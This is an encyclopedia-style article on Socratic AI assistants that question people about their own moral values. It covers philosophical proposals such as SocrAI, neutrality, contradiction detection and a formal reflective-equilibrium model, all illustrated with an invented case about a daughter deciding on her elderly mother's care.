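# AI assistants that help people examine their own values by questioning them

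## What does it mean to help someone examine their own values?

A Socratic assistant is an AI system that helps a person reason about a moral question, mainly by asking questions and testing the person's answers. It is named after Socrates, the Athenian philosopher who questioned people about courage, justice and piety. Philosophers have proposed such assistants, including one called SocrAI, and researchers have built and tried several. They are a type of artificial moral adviser, a term for any AI system meant to help people with moral decisions, including systems that simply recommend an answer. A Socratic assistant avoids recommending answers because the person has asked for help with thinking, and the values being examined are their own. The main dispute about these systems is whether their questions also push people towards particular conclusions.

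In an invented case, Ruth's mother is 84, lives alone and has fallen twice since Christmas. Ruth tells an assistant that her mother will have to go into a care home, and that she feels awful about it. The assistant asks what feels awful. "I promised her I'd never do it. You don't break a promise to your mother." The assistant asks why she is choosing the home, then. "Because she isn't safe. She'll fall again and nobody will be there. And I can't stand that flat, it's always freezing." The assistant asks what her mother wants. Ruth says her mother's mind is perfectly clear and she has said several times that she wants to stay. "Are there risks you think an adult should be free to run, even if the family hates it?" Ruth says of course there are. Her son climbs mountains, and it's his life. "How is your mother staying in her flat different from your son climbing mountains?" After a pause, Ruth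 writes, "I was going to say she can't look after herself, but mostly she can. I think it's me, because I can't bear the phone ringing at night."

### Values, preferences, beliefs and commitments

A value is something a person holds to be important across many situations and uses to judge actions, so not everything Ruth cares about in that exchange is a value. This definition follows the psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2022), who describes values as beliefs about desirable goals, bound up with feeling, that serve as standards for judging actions, policies and people. At least three of Ruth's values are involved: safety, keeping faith with her family, and letting people run their own lives. Schwartz sorts values into ten broad kinds and arranges them in a circle, with kinds that tend to conflict on opposite sides. Ruth's conflict is roughly between security and self-direction (independence of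 thought and action), which are on opposite sides. Schwartz notes that people can pursue both, but not in a single act. A person's value priorities are the relative importance they report giving their values at a given moment.

Schwartz also gives a reason to start from a concrete decision. In everyday life, people are rarely aware of their values until they consider an action that has conflicting implications for several values they cherish. Steinert (2023), in *Psychology and Value*, reports a related suggestion by the psychologists Gregory Maio and James Olson that values are like truisms because people seldom question them. Two people who both endorse loyalty may also mean different things by it. To Ruth it means keeping the promise, while to her brother it might mean making sure their mother never spends a night on the kitchen floor.

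Ruth's dislike of the cold flat, by contrast, is a preference, because she doesn't think anyone else ought to share it. *Towards a Sociology of Attitudes* makes a similar distinction between personal tastes or feelings and judgements, meant to apply generally, about what is good or what others ought to do.

"She'll fall again and nobody will be there" is a factual belief, and evidence can bear on it. Steinert, describing the psychologist Milton Rokeach's account of attitudes, notes that a single attitude usually combines beliefs about facts with beliefs about what is desirable. Ruth's "it will have to be a care home" does both. If she learned that a pendant alarm would bring a neighbour within ten minutes, much of her moral difficulty might disappear without any change in her values, and an assistant that asked only about values would not find this out.

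A commitment is a moral judgement or principle that a person currently accepts. It can be general ("you don't break a promise to your mother") or particular (a parent's judgement that her son may climb if he wants to). Two commitments can contradict each other because each is a claim about what is right or wrong. Values such as safety and freedom can favour different choices, but they aren't claims, so they can't contradict each other.

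### Refutation and midwifery

The question about the mountains is an example of the elenchus, a Greek word for refutation or putting to the test. John Cooper sets out the steps in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Socrates (469–399 BC)* (1998). Someone states a thesis. Socrates asks for clarifications and for the person's opinions on related matters. He then argues that the thesis is inconsistent with something in those answers, and the person sees no way to resist the argument. Ruth's thesis is that she should move her mother. Her later answers are that capable adults may take risks with their own lives, and that her mother is a capable adult who wants to stay.

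Plato describes the procedure in general terms in the *Sophist* (translated by Harold North Fowler in *Plato in Twelve Volumes*, 1921). A visiting stranger describes questioners who ask a man convinced of his own good sense about his opinions, then "collect those opinions and compare them with one another" to show him that they conflict. Those who see the conflict become angry with themselves and gentler towards other people. The stranger compares the questioners to physicians who won't prescribe food until they have cleared an obstruction. The man benefits because he no longer thinks he knows more than he does.

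In *Plato's Philosopher*, published in the London Review of Books, the philosopher Donald Davidson says that the elenchus, Socrates' method of questioning, is logically just a way to show that a set of propositions is inconsistent. Cooper points out that if a person contradicts himself, at least one thing he said is false, but the contradiction doesn't show which. Socrates often proceeds as if it did. When Euthyphro, a religious expert, defines the pious as whatever pleases all the gods and then accepts ideas that contradict this, Socrates throws out the definition and asks for another. He doesn't usually consider whether the later ideas were wrong instead.

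Ruth, in the same position, could give up the plan, decide she has been too relaxed about her son, or find a difference between the two cases, such as that her son chose the mountains but her mother did not choose to become unsteady. An assistant that always treats the person's first statement as the one to drop is taking a side, even if it never recommends anything.

The label "Socratic" also reveals little about how a system works. *Socratic philosophizing* (2020) recounts that Gregory Vlastos, who wrote an influential account of the elenchus, later conceded that his account was true of only one dialogue, the *Gorgias*, and gave up the view that Socrates had a single approach.

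Showing people their inconsistencies can also change what they value. Rokeach developed a method for this called value self-confrontation. The researcher gives people feedback about a mismatch between their values, what they expect of themselves and how they behave. The mismatch troubles them, and some change their values to relieve the discomfort. Steinert reports some experimental evidence that the method works. So an assistant that points out a conflict may change the person's values as well as record them.

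Ruth's last remark, that she herself can't bear the phone ringing, is closer to the other kind of Socratic questioning, maieutics (from the Greek for midwifery), which helps a person bring out a view they already have in some unformed state. The source is Plato's *Theaetetus*, in the same 1921 edition. Theaetetus, a young mathematician, can't say what knowledge is but can't stop worrying about it. Socrates tells him he is in labour. Socrates says that he practises his mother's trade, midwifery, on minds, and that he questions others because he is barren himself, with no wisdom of his own to hand over. He says that those who make progress with him have learned nothing from him, but "have found in themselves many fair things".

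Burnyeat (2012), in *Socratic midwifery, Platonic inspiration*, sets this against the teaching of the sophists, the paid teachers of the day, who on Plato's picture treated a pupil as an empty container for their own ideas. (Burnyeat also argues that the comparison is Plato's invention. Theaetetus knows all the gossip about Socrates and has never heard this part.)

Maieutics involves testing ideas as well as listening to them. Socrates says the greatest thing about his art is that it can test whether a mind has produced something genuine or "a mere image, an imposture". Burnyeat agrees that this is Socrates' most important task, and that it has no counterpart in ordinary midwifery. Ruth's remark about the phone may be the truth about her motives, or it may only be guilt at the end of a bad week, in which case a good midwife would ask again. On Burnyeat's reading, the pupil has help but works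 out for himself what his ideas are worth, and anyone who designs an assistant has to decide how much help it should give.

### Reflective equilibrium

The American philosopher John Rawls described a possible end point for this sort of examination, called reflective equilibrium, which a person reaches when she has adjusted her judgements and principles to each other until they fit. *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007), a set of Harvard seminar notes, presents the account in Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* as a procedure. The person begins with her moral judgements, sets aside the unreliable ones, and proposes principles that would account for the rest. Wherever a principle and a judgement conflict, she revises one of them and repeats the process. The equilibrium is narrow if she considers only principles that more or less match what she already thinks, so that she corrects only a few discrepancies.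 It is wide if she considers every set of principles she might plausibly come to accept, together with the philosophical arguments for them. Rawls favoured the wide version, though he doubted that anyone could complete it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* notes. In the narrow version, Ruth might end up with "capable adults may run their own risks" plus an exception or two. In the wide version, she would also have to take seriously the idea that grown children owe their parents no special care, and her views might change much more.

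Rawls wrote that "moral philosophy is Socratic", meaning that people may want to change their judgements once they see the principles behind them. Like the elenchus, his method leaves open which of two conflicting elements should give way. It also doesn't assume that there is only one equilibrium to find. Setting aside unreliable judgements is awkward in practice, because Rawls would exclude those that people make while upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain or lose by the answer. Applied strictly, this would exclude nearly everything Ruth typed. The Harvard notes raise a similar worry, that moral outrage might be a better guide to serious wrongs than calm is.

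Even so, the idea has attracted people who build software, and a computer can now run a formal model of the adjustment. *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems* (Jonker, Cavalcante Siebert and Murukannaiah, 2023) uses wide reflective equilibrium as the basis of a design in which a person and a program reflect on values together. In its worked example, someone who wants to negotiate fairly must first decide whether fairness means a return in proportion to what each party put in, equal shares, or more for whoever needs more. Ruth and her brother would face the same three options in dividing up the weekend visits. The program can calculate and report different measures of fairness, but the human must give the final agreement to any change.

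A protected value, also called a sacred value, is one that a person refuses to trade for ordinary goods such as money. Suppose Ruth's brother offered her £10,000 to forget the promise. If the offer itself offended her, rather than the amount, keeping her word to her mother would be a protected value for her.

### Questioning and other kinds of help

Ruth could have looked for a different sort of help. An adviser would have told her what to do, perhaps to try a fortnight's stay before deciding. A persuader would have started with a conclusion in mind and used whatever was likely to lead her to it. A mediator would have looked for terms that both Ruth and someone she disagreed with, such as her brother, could accept. A questioner works with Ruth alone and leaves the conclusion to her.

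Francesca Rossi argues in *The Maieutic Machine* for AI that asks questions such as which values are in tension, whose perspective may be missing, and what evidence could make you reconsider. Rossi concedes that people sometimes just need information or a straight answer, and that a machine that answered every practical request with another question would soon become frustrating.

Phrasing something as a question doesn't reliably show which kind of help it is. "Have you thought how you'd feel if she died on that floor?" is a question, but it works as an argument for the care home. Rossi sees the danger in milder cases too. A questioner can shape where a conversation goes by choosing what to ask, which assumption to challenge and when to carry on, and the person may not notice because questions seem less directive than statements.

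These assistants now commonly run on a language model, a program that developers train on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. This training enables the model to converse about almost anything. A developer sets its role with a prompt, a written instruction such as "Ask one question at a time and never recommend a choice." With a different prompt, the same model would give advice or try to sell the user a product.

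### Three senses of neutrality

Someone who wants an assistant to ask questions without arguing for a position presumably wants it to be neutral, but "neutral" can mean several things. The political philosopher Alan Patten distinguishes three of them in *Liberal Neutrality* (2012). He is writing about governments and the ways of life their citizens pursue, but his distinctions also apply fairly well to questioners.

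An assistant has a neutral aim if nobody designed it to bring about any particular conclusion, but its questions can still favor one. Patten imagines legislators who have no opinion on whether the majority religion is true and establish it only because they expect it to make the state more effective. Their policy plainly favors one religion, even though their aim is neutral between religions. Similarly, a developer with no view about care homes might, from fear of lawsuits, instruct a model to ask about physical danger whenever a user mentions an elderly person, so Ruth's conversation would turn to falls.

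Equal treatment means that the assistant tests every position by the same standards and with the same effort. It can still have unequal effects. In Patten's example, a local authority opens a public field to any team sport. Softball players and cricketers have the same rights to it, but if hardly anyone in town plays cricket, the cricketers will never have enough players for a game. Ruth's assistant did not treat her options equally. It asked a hard question about moving her mother but none about leaving her where she is, though it could have asked who would hear her if she fell.

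Patten observes that equal treatment is a separate idea only if one can measure what goes in independently of what comes out. Money is easy to count, so a philanthropist can do this with two good causes by giving them equal sums instead of whatever sums would make them equally successful. It is much less clear what would make two questions equally hard on Ruth, and counting questions doesn't measure how hard they are on her.

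An assistant has a neutral effect if using it makes no conclusion more likely than it would otherwise have been. Suppose that 60% of people in Ruth's position would choose the care home unaided, and that 60% still choose it after talking to the assistant. The effect is neutral, even if many people changed their minds in each direction. Such an assistant might still treat the options unequally. Patten describes a state that taxes the goods used in one way of life at 15% and those used in a rival one at 25%. This treatment is unequal even if neither way of life becomes more or less popular. Similarly, an assistant could cross-examine only the people who favour the care home, without changing any of their minds.

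So an assistant can be neutral in one of these senses but not the others, and some philosophers doubt that any questioner could manage all three. Patten thinks neutral effect is too much to ask of a state, because almost every policy, including basic liberties, makes some ways of life harder to pursue. It may also be the wrong standard for an assistant. Suppose many people choose the care home because they have never heard of pendant alarms, and the assistant asks everyone what would happen in the first ten minutes after a fall. Fewer people will then choose the home. If steering means moving people towards a conclusion through questions, whether or not anyone intends it, the assistant has steered them, though Ruth might well be glad that it asked.

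## Why did philosophers propose a Socratic assistant?

The Socratic assistant came out of a debate about moral enhancement, the use of technology to make people morally better. The debate began with drugs and brain stimulation. Some philosophers hoped that substances such as oxytocin would make people more trusting and more willing to cooperate, but critics objected that trusting people who don't deserve it is no improvement. Software seemed less risky because it doesn't act directly on the brain. Philosophers proposed the Socratic assistant in reaction to two early software designs for advisers that told people what to do.

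### Advisers that work from the user's own values

Savulescu and Maslen (2015), in *Moral enhancement and artificial intelligence*, proposed an AI that would monitor conditions affecting a person's moral judgement, point out biases and recommend actions based on that person's own values. According to Lara and Deckers (2019), whose *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* put forward the Socratic alternative, the user of Savulescu and Maslen's system chooses values from a list and ranks them, and the system recommends whatever fits the ranking. If Ruth put safety above independence, the system would presumably recommend the care home, and if she reversed the two, it would recommend leaving her mother where she is. Savulescu and Maslen thought that letting each user supply her own values would get round an old difficulty for moral enhancement, that people can't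 agree on a single account of right action.

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, based their design on the "ideal observer", an imaginary judge that the philosopher Roderick Firth used in 1952 to explain what moral statements mean. Firth's observer knows every non-moral fact, can hold all of them in mind at once, has no personal stake, feels no passion and never contradicts itself. Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser would come close to this, but would start from the user's principles. In many of their examples, the software finds a small practical fact, such as which bin a cup goes in for someone who cares about the environment, or which eggs to buy for someone who worries about animals and can't tell from the packaging. Users could also pick a ready-made version, such as a Catholic one programmed by Catholic experts. Experts would set limits on every version,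 so that no user could get advice on killing or stealing.

Giubilini and Savulescu suggest that this adviser could also ask questions as part of its setup. Most people can't state their moral theory, so the software could ask them what they find acceptable in various situations, work out rules from the answers, and use those rules for later recommendations.

Lara and Deckers object that the user of either system has too little to do. Once Ruth has ranked her values, she only has to accept or reject a recommendation, and she can do that without understanding how it follows from the ranking. If the system broke down the next day, she would make such decisions hardly any better than before. They also object that neither system encourages her to question the ranking. People are reluctant to change their values, and Lara and Deckers expect them to be even more reluctant when a machine they trust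 has given them advice based on those values. They note that Savulescu and Maslen conceded that their own system might encourage deference rather than reflection.

Giubilini and Savulescu had anticipated part of this, noting that their adviser would sometimes make recommendations its user found hard to accept. They imagine a person who adopts utilitarianism, roughly the view that one should do whatever produces the most good overall, and is then advised to give away most of their income. This person might settle for giving a third, or might decide not to be a utilitarian after all. Either way, the advice has moved them towards reflective equilibrium. The reply is fair but limited, because it depends on the advice surprising the user. Ruth had already decided on the care home, so a system that took her ranking and recommended the same thing would give her nothing to think about.

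Lara and Deckers are harsher about designs that hand moral decisions over to machines altogether. The philosopher Eric Dietrich had even suggested that humanity should die out and leave the world to better-behaved robots. Lara and Deckers object, among other things, that a machine making our moral decisions would freeze morality at the time it was programmed. One built in the nineteenth century, for example, might have been programmed with that century's views on slavery.

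### Six jobs for a questioner

In Lara and Deckers' alternative, the user proposes an answer to her problem, the system tests it with questions, and the user decides. The system doesn't start with a list of values. The user ends up with a judgement that has survived checks on its facts, logic and ethics. Lara and Deckers borrow the figure of the midwife from Plato, but they don't think the user has a hidden truth inside her. They found precedents in teaching software. One program presented the real case of Dax Cowart, a badly burned man who insisted on his right to stop treatment. It asked users from time to time whether doctors should let him die, and in between showed them other perspectives, including interviews with Cowart's mother, doctor and lawyer.

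Lara and Deckers list six functions for their system, all of which could help Ruth. One is to check the facts behind a judgement. Ruth assumes that her mother will be safe in a care home, so the system could ask whether she knows how often residents fall there. If her judgement rests on a factual mistake, Lara and Deckers want the system to require her to revise it.

The system would also help clarify concepts. Ruth promised her mother that she would "never do it", but she may have meant that she would never use a care home or only that she would never abandon her, and what she has to do now to keep the promise depends on which she meant. Lara and Deckers want the software to draw on experts in ethics as well as dictionaries, because words like "person" and "death" involve moral assumptions that a dictionary can't settle.

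The system would also check the logic of a person's argument for fallacies, bad generalisations and weak analogies. The question about Ruth's son and his mountains is an example. Lara and Deckers go further and require all of a person's judgements to fit under one ultimate criterion. Ruth defends her son's climbing on grounds of his freedom and the care home on grounds of her mother's welfare, so the system would ask her for a principle that reconciles the two. Many moral philosophers think that several principles matter and that none of them always comes first, so they would disagree with the assistant before it had recommended anything.

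Good logic can still lead to absurd conclusions, so the system would test whether a judgement is ethically plausible. It would show Ruth what the main ethical theories imply about her case and warn her if she strayed far from common sense or the law. If she planned to move her mother without asking, it could point out that most people would let a clear-headed adult make that decision for herself. Lara and Deckers intend such warnings only as a prompt to think harder, and they say the system shouldn't be biased towards the common view.

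It would also use sensors to monitor sleep, meals, hormones, heat and noise for conditions that make it harder to think well. If Ruth was typing after another night of listening for the phone, it might suggest that she wait until tomorrow. Once she had made a decision, it would help her carry it out, much as hospital software helps a doctor get from symptoms to a treatment. If she decided to leave her mother in the flat, it could look for a pendant alarm and suggest who might answer it.

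Lara and Deckers give fourteen sample questions. Some are open, such as "What makes you think that?", but half begin with "Do you know" or "Are you aware", and the assistant uses these to tell the user something. For example, an assistant that asks Ruth "Are you aware that both assertions are contradictory?" is telling her that she has contradicted herself. An assistant like this doesn't choose her conclusion, but it constantly judges her reasoning, so she needs to be able to tell when it has made a mistake.

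Lara and Deckers concede that a better argument doesn't guarantee better conduct, but they expect good reasons to motivate people, especially when people have reached the conclusion themselves. They also expect people to trust the machine more than a human discussion partner, because it lacks many human weaknesses. This conflicts with their criticism of earlier designs, where they worried that trust in a reliable machine would stop people reconsidering their values. The same trust could lead Ruth to accept that she had contradicted herself when she hadn't.

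### SocrAI and the human teacher

Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, expanded the proposal into an assistant called SocrAI. His main argument for it is about autonomy, by which he means governing oneself by values one has thought about and identifies with. A drug that makes someone kinder bypasses their reasoning, as do some nudges, which are ways of presenting a choice that make one option more likely to be chosen. A machine that had learned a person's habits could nudge them very precisely. Lara wants SocrAI to train people's reasoning so that they can eventually manage without it.

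Lara adds cognitive empathy to the six functions. This is the ability to work out what another person thinks and feels, and someone can have it without wanting to help, as a con artist might. Lara chooses this kind of empathy because an assistant that taught compassion would be teaching a particular value. SocrAI would use virtual reality to develop it. For example, Ruth could put on a headset and go through a first day in a care home as a new resident. Lara suggests that the virtual body should represent a role, such as "new resident", rather than a particular personality, to keep bias out of the experience.

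For the same reason, Lara's general rule is that SocrAI must be neutral about substantive values, meaning views about what is good or right. It may insist only on procedural values, such as consistency, clear concepts and respect for evidence. Lara considers the objection that this would produce clever debaters with no morals, closer to the sophists than to Socrates. He answers that many moral positions fail the procedural tests, though more than one may pass, so people who reason well will still disagree. A consistent and well-informed egoist seems to be a hard case for this answer. Lara could exclude the egoist because he thinks moral values need a justification that considers everyone's interests equally, but some philosophers would call that requirement a substantive value.

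A trained philosopher could use the same method, but Lara argues that a machine could also search more information, monitor the user's tiredness, and be available at any hour in many languages. In 2021 he thought a human would be better at the conversation itself, because the software of the time was slow and missed much of what people leave unsaid. Language models have since removed most of that human advantage.

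Lara thinks a machine would be more neutral than a human teacher because it has no emotions to bias it. This argument is weaker for a language model, which has learned from human writing and may have picked up the writers' biases without their emotions. Lara says SocrAI shouldn't look like a person or an animal, or imitate its user's moods, because attachment would make people dependent on it and easier to manipulate. Two years earlier, he and Deckers had suggested nearly the opposite, an assistant whose "personality" resembled the user's, to build trust. Companies usually make their chatbots sound friendly, so many of today's chatbots wouldn't meet Lara's later requirements. Lara admits that a cold assistant might put people off at first, but he thinks shy or irritable people could do better with one than with a human teacher.

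Lara also thinks the machine would motivate people more, partly because they could pause it at any time and ask for its sources. A human teacher could also provide sources, though more slowly.

### Should the questioner have opinions?

Volkman and Gabriels (2023), in *AI Moral Enhancement*, agree with Lara and Deckers that people need a discussion partner more than an adviser, but think their proposal leaves out most of what made Socrates worth talking to. "He was a philosopher, not a neutral librarian", they write. They propose several AI mentors, each speaking from a different tradition. A virtual Confucius might press Ruth on what children owe their parents, and a virtual Epictetus, based on the Stoic philosopher, might ask why she torments herself over falls she can't prevent. The mentors could also argue with each other, and Ruth would decide what to take from them.

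Volkman and Gabriels reason that moral progress has come from argument among people with different views, helped by books, so an assistant should reproduce that argument. They compare each mentor in their system to an interactive book and the whole system to a library. No single mentor is neutral, but they think the collection could approach neutrality. That presumably depends on who chooses the mentors. They would judge the system by whether its users became clearer, deeper and more sensitive in moral discussion, and they say only evidence could settle whether it would work.

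Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, support the Socratic design for a different reason: it gets people to see a moral point for themselves. If it's raining, Rahij can tell Sonja so, which leaves her relying on his word, or he can point at the window and let her see the rain. Landes and colleagues call a system that issues moral advice for people to follow an "authority machine", and they put both of the earlier advisers in this class. A system that gets people to see the point for themselves is an "inspiration machine".

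There's nothing wrong with taking someone's word about the rain. In moral matters, they argue, it's a poor substitute for understanding. A person who has learned on authority that she shouldn't steal from a friend, but doesn't understand why, won't know what to do in an unfamiliar case. They also draw on arguments that people owe it to their communities to do their own moral thinking, and that character needs practice. (Taking moral advice on trust, they say, is like skipping leg day at the gym.)

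Landes and colleagues argue that the user's attitude matters as much as whether the assistant phrases something as a question or a statement. A pointed question can work as an instruction, and a flat statement can start somebody thinking. Users will defer to the assistant if they regard it as a moral expert and ignore it if they regard it as a bullshitter. Landes and colleagues want something in between, and concede that this leaves designers with much work to do. They also hold that an assistant enhances people morally only if it improves their motives, a higher standard than that of Lara and Deckers, who treated better motives as a likely side effect. They argue that questioning would improve motives, but they report no trial of it.

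### Advisers that argue back

Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon*, returns to the adviser that works from the user's own values, but makes it much more argumentative. He thinks an adviser with a fixed creed can only defend that creed, and that people have little reason to choose such an adviser unless they already partly agree with it. This objection applies to each of Volkman and Gabriels's mentors individually, though Volkman and Gabriels never meant people to rely on just one. Lang also doubts that a Socratic assistant could be open to all values, because something has to determine which questions and objections it raises. He would prefer an assistant that is openly personalised to one falsely presented as neutral.

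His adviser would keep two models of the user, one of who she is and one of who she wants to be, and try to bring them closer together. This becomes difficult when she rejects what the models imply. Suppose Ruth has said for years that she wants to be someone who keeps her word, and now says that promises to parents don't count. The adviser may have misunderstood her all along, her values may have changed, or she may be worn out and making excuses. The adviser has to decide which values to hold her to, a difficulty Lang calls the Anchoring Problem. It would miss a real change of heart if it always held her to her old values, but accepting every revision would help her excuse anything.

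Lang's solution is "co-reasoning", in which the user and the adviser must give each other reasons. The adviser confronts the user with gaps between the values she states, the person she hopes to become and how she behaves. It might ask Ruth what she felt when it mentioned the promise, whether she has kept difficult promises before, and what is different this time. A sudden, drastic change needs more explanation than a slight one. If the answers don't settle the matter, the adviser doesn't change its models until it learns more. If Ruth felt she had betrayed herself, that would be some evidence that she was making excuses, but Lang warns against relying on such feelings, since Huckleberry Finn feels guilty about helping Jim escape from slavery even though he is right to help him.

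Lang, however, requires users to justify only the claim that their values have changed, not the values themselves. Someone who never wavered from bad values and always acted on them would have little to justify, so part of Lara and Deckers's objection to the early advisers applies here too. Lang replies that bad values should tend not to last under close self-examination, but he gives no evidence for this.

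Lang also considers the worry that a personal adviser would cut people off from influences other than their own opinions. He thinks this depends on the person. Someone who wants to be a more attentive father will probably spend more time with his family. Someone whose ideal is radical self-reliance might become insular, but Lang blames the ideal for that rather than the adviser. This distinction might not help a person whose moral outlook had narrowed in this way.

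### Would anyone put up with it?

Lara takes seriously the objection that many people would close the window if their computer kept asking them "Why? And why?" People in Plato's early dialogues often react to Socrates with hostility, and Lara connects this with Socrates professing ignorance while relying on doctrines of his own. Lara sees a basis for a more cooperative response in Socrates's role as a midwife in the *Theaetetus*. He thinks users could respond as cooperatively to SocrAI's questions if they saw that it wasn't steering them toward a predetermined conclusion. Human groups also offer the pleasure of working something out together, which Lara doesn't expect a machine to provide.

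He still expects the process to be confusing and often unpleasant, but hopes the satisfactions of an examined life will make up for it. He accepts that only people who share, to some extent, Socrates' belief that an unexamined life isn't worth living will be willing to take part. That's a large concession in a proposal for making people morally better, because the people willing to take part may well need it least. Landes and colleagues agree that facing one's own inconsistencies can be infuriating, while taking advice is easy. This doesn't trouble Volkman and Gabriels, who think a philosopher's job is to make things harder. The objection is weaker for someone like Ruth, who asked for help with her thinking, though she may have expected far fewer questions.

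## Can software show people where their commitments conflict?

An assistant needs a record of a person's views before it can tell them that those views conflict. For a design in which a person and a program reflect together, Jonker and colleagues suggest storing principles as rules or measurable indicators, and particular judgements as a collection of decisions already accepted as moral. The person and the program share this record, and whichever finds a mismatch alerts the other.

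Mistakes can enter at this stage. When the assistant asked Ruth whether there are risks an adult should be free to run, she said of course there are. A program that stores her answer as "a capable adult may run any risk she likes" makes her view much stronger than it was, and may then find a contradiction that its own wording created. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates judgements, the views a person holds, from principles, which are candidate representations of her outlook. By that standard the stored rule is only a guess about Ruth, and the assistant ought to check it with her before using it to challenge her views.

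If she confirms it, the program can put each entry into logical notation and work out what follows. If a capable adult may take any risk she likes with her own life, and Ruth's mother is a capable adult, and living alone in the flat endangers nobody else, then her mother may stay. But Ruth also holds that her mother may not stay. The program now has a contradiction, and it can trace the steps back to show her which commitments led to it. No two of her four commitments contradict each other, so a program that only compared pairs would miss the conflict.

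*Incoherent by Design?* (2026) applies a similar procedure to language models' answers to moral questions. A model answers three questions about the same scenario. Software agents running on Google's Gemini and human annotators then rewrite the answers as statements in modal logic, which has symbols for ideas like "must" and "may". The researchers compare the three sets of statements in pairs, looking for conflicting conditions or incompatible premises. Translating even a model's answers into logic takes some human help, and what Ruth types late at night would probably be harder to translate.

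### Contradictions, like cases and conduct

Much of what people call inconsistency is weaker than a contradiction.

Ruth lets her son climb mountains and won't let her mother stay in the flat. Those two verdicts are consistent unless the cases are alike in every way that matters, and it was the assistant that suggested they were. A program can list similarities between an old woman on a staircase and a young man on a rock face, but whether the differences matter is itself a moral question. If Ruth says that her son chose his danger and her mother didn't choose hers, logic alone can't show that she is making excuses. So an assistant has much better reason to ask her about this kind of conflict than to call it an error.

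A gap between principle and conduct is different again. Suppose Ruth thinks people should keep their promises to their parents, and has twice promised to visit on a Sunday and not gone. "I ought to have gone" and "I didn't go" can both be true. She may not really hold the principle, or she may hold it but have been too exhausted to go. The program would also need information about what she did, and its only source would usually be her own account.

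Opposed values, such as freedom and obedience, conflict in what they motivate people to do, as *The Structure of Value Change* explains, but they don't contradict each other. Someone who refuses to put any price on a promise can also look inconsistent, though the refusal may be deliberate.

### How often would it be wrong?

Published error rates come from related tasks. In *Enhancing Goal-oriented Proactive Dialogue Systems via Consistency Reflection and Correction* (2025), ChatGPT correctly identified 245 of 261 inconsistencies (94%) in ordinary goal-directed conversations. A smaller model trained on ChatGPT's annotations identified 227 of 242 (also 94%). These conversations weren't about moral views, which tend to be vaguer and to have unspoken exceptions.

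The detection rate also doesn't measure false alarms, which may matter more to a user. Twenty recorded commitments make 190 pairs. If three of those pairs conflict, and the program wrongly flags one harmless pair in twenty, Ruth will see about nine false alarms alongside three real conflicts. She would be right to stop trusting the program, and a less confident user might start apologising for contradictions that don't exist.

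When someone seems to contradict himself, people normally look for a charitable explanation. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a man who says he likes French food but avoids French restaurants. He may only like it home-cooked, or he may not want to admit that he can't afford the restaurants. The study asked 13 language models to explain how two apparently contradictory statements could both be true, and found clear limits in how well they did it. Longer reasoning was associated with less success, so giving a model more time to think may not help. These limits are a serious weakness for a Socratic assistant, which ought to look for a sympathetic reading before it reports a conflict.

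Some recent prototypes analyse what users say without looking for contradictions. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (2026) describes one called CONSIDER. After a structured disagreement, separate language models identify areas of agreement, disagreement and possible agreement in the transcript, assess how far the user admitted uncertainty, and judge how strongly considerations such as autonomy, harm and fairness featured. The system shows evidence from the transcript for this last judgement. An inconsistency checker could usefully do the same, so that Ruth could look at her own sentence and say that it isn't what she meant. None of these projects measures how often a model wrongly tells a user that her moral views conflict.

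### A model of the adjustment

Once Ruth accepts that there is a conflict, she has to revise something. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) turns the back-and-forth of reflective equilibrium into a procedure that a computer can run. The model starts with a fixed list of sentences on a topic, with their negations, and a fixed set of valid arguments connecting them. A person's commitments are the sentences she accepts. She can't accept both a sentence and its negation, but she may hold less obvious contradictions, and she may have no view on some sentences. A theory is a fully consistent set of principles drawn from the same list, and its content is everything that follows from it.

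The model scores each combination of commitments and theory on three measures, none of which can exceed 1.

Account measures how well the theory fits the commitments. The program counts 1 for every commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for every sentence the theory implies that the person hasn't accepted. It divides the total by the number of sentences on the topic (a sentence and its negation count as one), squares the result and subtracts the square from 1. Because of the squaring, a mismatch lowers the score more when there are already others.

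A theory scores high on systematicity when it has few principles relative to its content. The program subtracts 1 from the number of principles, divides the result by the number of sentences in the theory's content, squares that, and subtracts it from 1. A theory with a single principle therefore always scores 1.

Faithfulness measures how much of the person's starting position she has kept. The program counts the initial commitments that she has dropped or reversed, divides that count by the number of sentences on the topic, squares the result and subtracts it from 1. Taking on new commitments doesn't lower the score.

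The overall score, Z, is a weighted sum:

Z = (αA × account) + (αS × systematicity) + (αF × faithfulness)

The three weights, written as alphas, add up to 1. The program first holds the commitments fixed and picks the theory with the highest Z. It then holds that theory fixed and picks the commitments with the highest Z, and it repeats these two steps until neither changes anything. Z never falls, and there are only finitely many combinations, so the process always stops. It may not stop at the best combination, because each step changes only one half of the person's position. When Beisbart and colleagues ran it from 500 random starting points on a small topic, it reached the best score in 95% of cases. With 500 random choices of weights, it did so in 88%. When two options tie, the program picks one at random, so the same starting point can lead to different results.

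### Ruth, with numbers

Take four sentences. The principle is that a capable adult may run any risk she likes with her own life. The others are that Ruth's son may climb, that her mother may stay in the flat, and that her mother may go on using the stepladder to change her light bulbs. Assume that the principle implies the other three. Ruth starts by accepting the principle and her son's climbing, and rejecting both the flat and the stepladder. (She has seen the stepladder.)

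Beisbart and colleagues use weights of 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness in their examples. The program first tries the principle alone as a theory. It conflicts with two of Ruth's four commitments, so account is 1 − (2/4)², or 0.75. Systematicity is 1, and so is faithfulness, since she hasn't changed anything yet. Z is about 0.91. A rival theory lists her three particular verdicts: yes to the climbing, no to the flat, no to the stepladder. It fits her commitments better, with an account of 0.94, because it conflicts only with the principle. But it needs three principles to cover four sentences, so its systematicity is 0.75 and Z is about 0.84. Every other theory also scores lower than the single principle. The program adopts the principle and then revises Ruth's commitments. It scores highest by reversing both verdicts about her mother, so that her mother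 stays in the flat and keeps the stepladder.

If the weights are changed to 0.50 for account, 0.10 for systematicity and 0.40 for faithfulness, the list of verdicts scores 0.94 at the first step and the single principle scores 0.88. The program adopts the list, so Ruth gives up the principle and her mother goes into the home.

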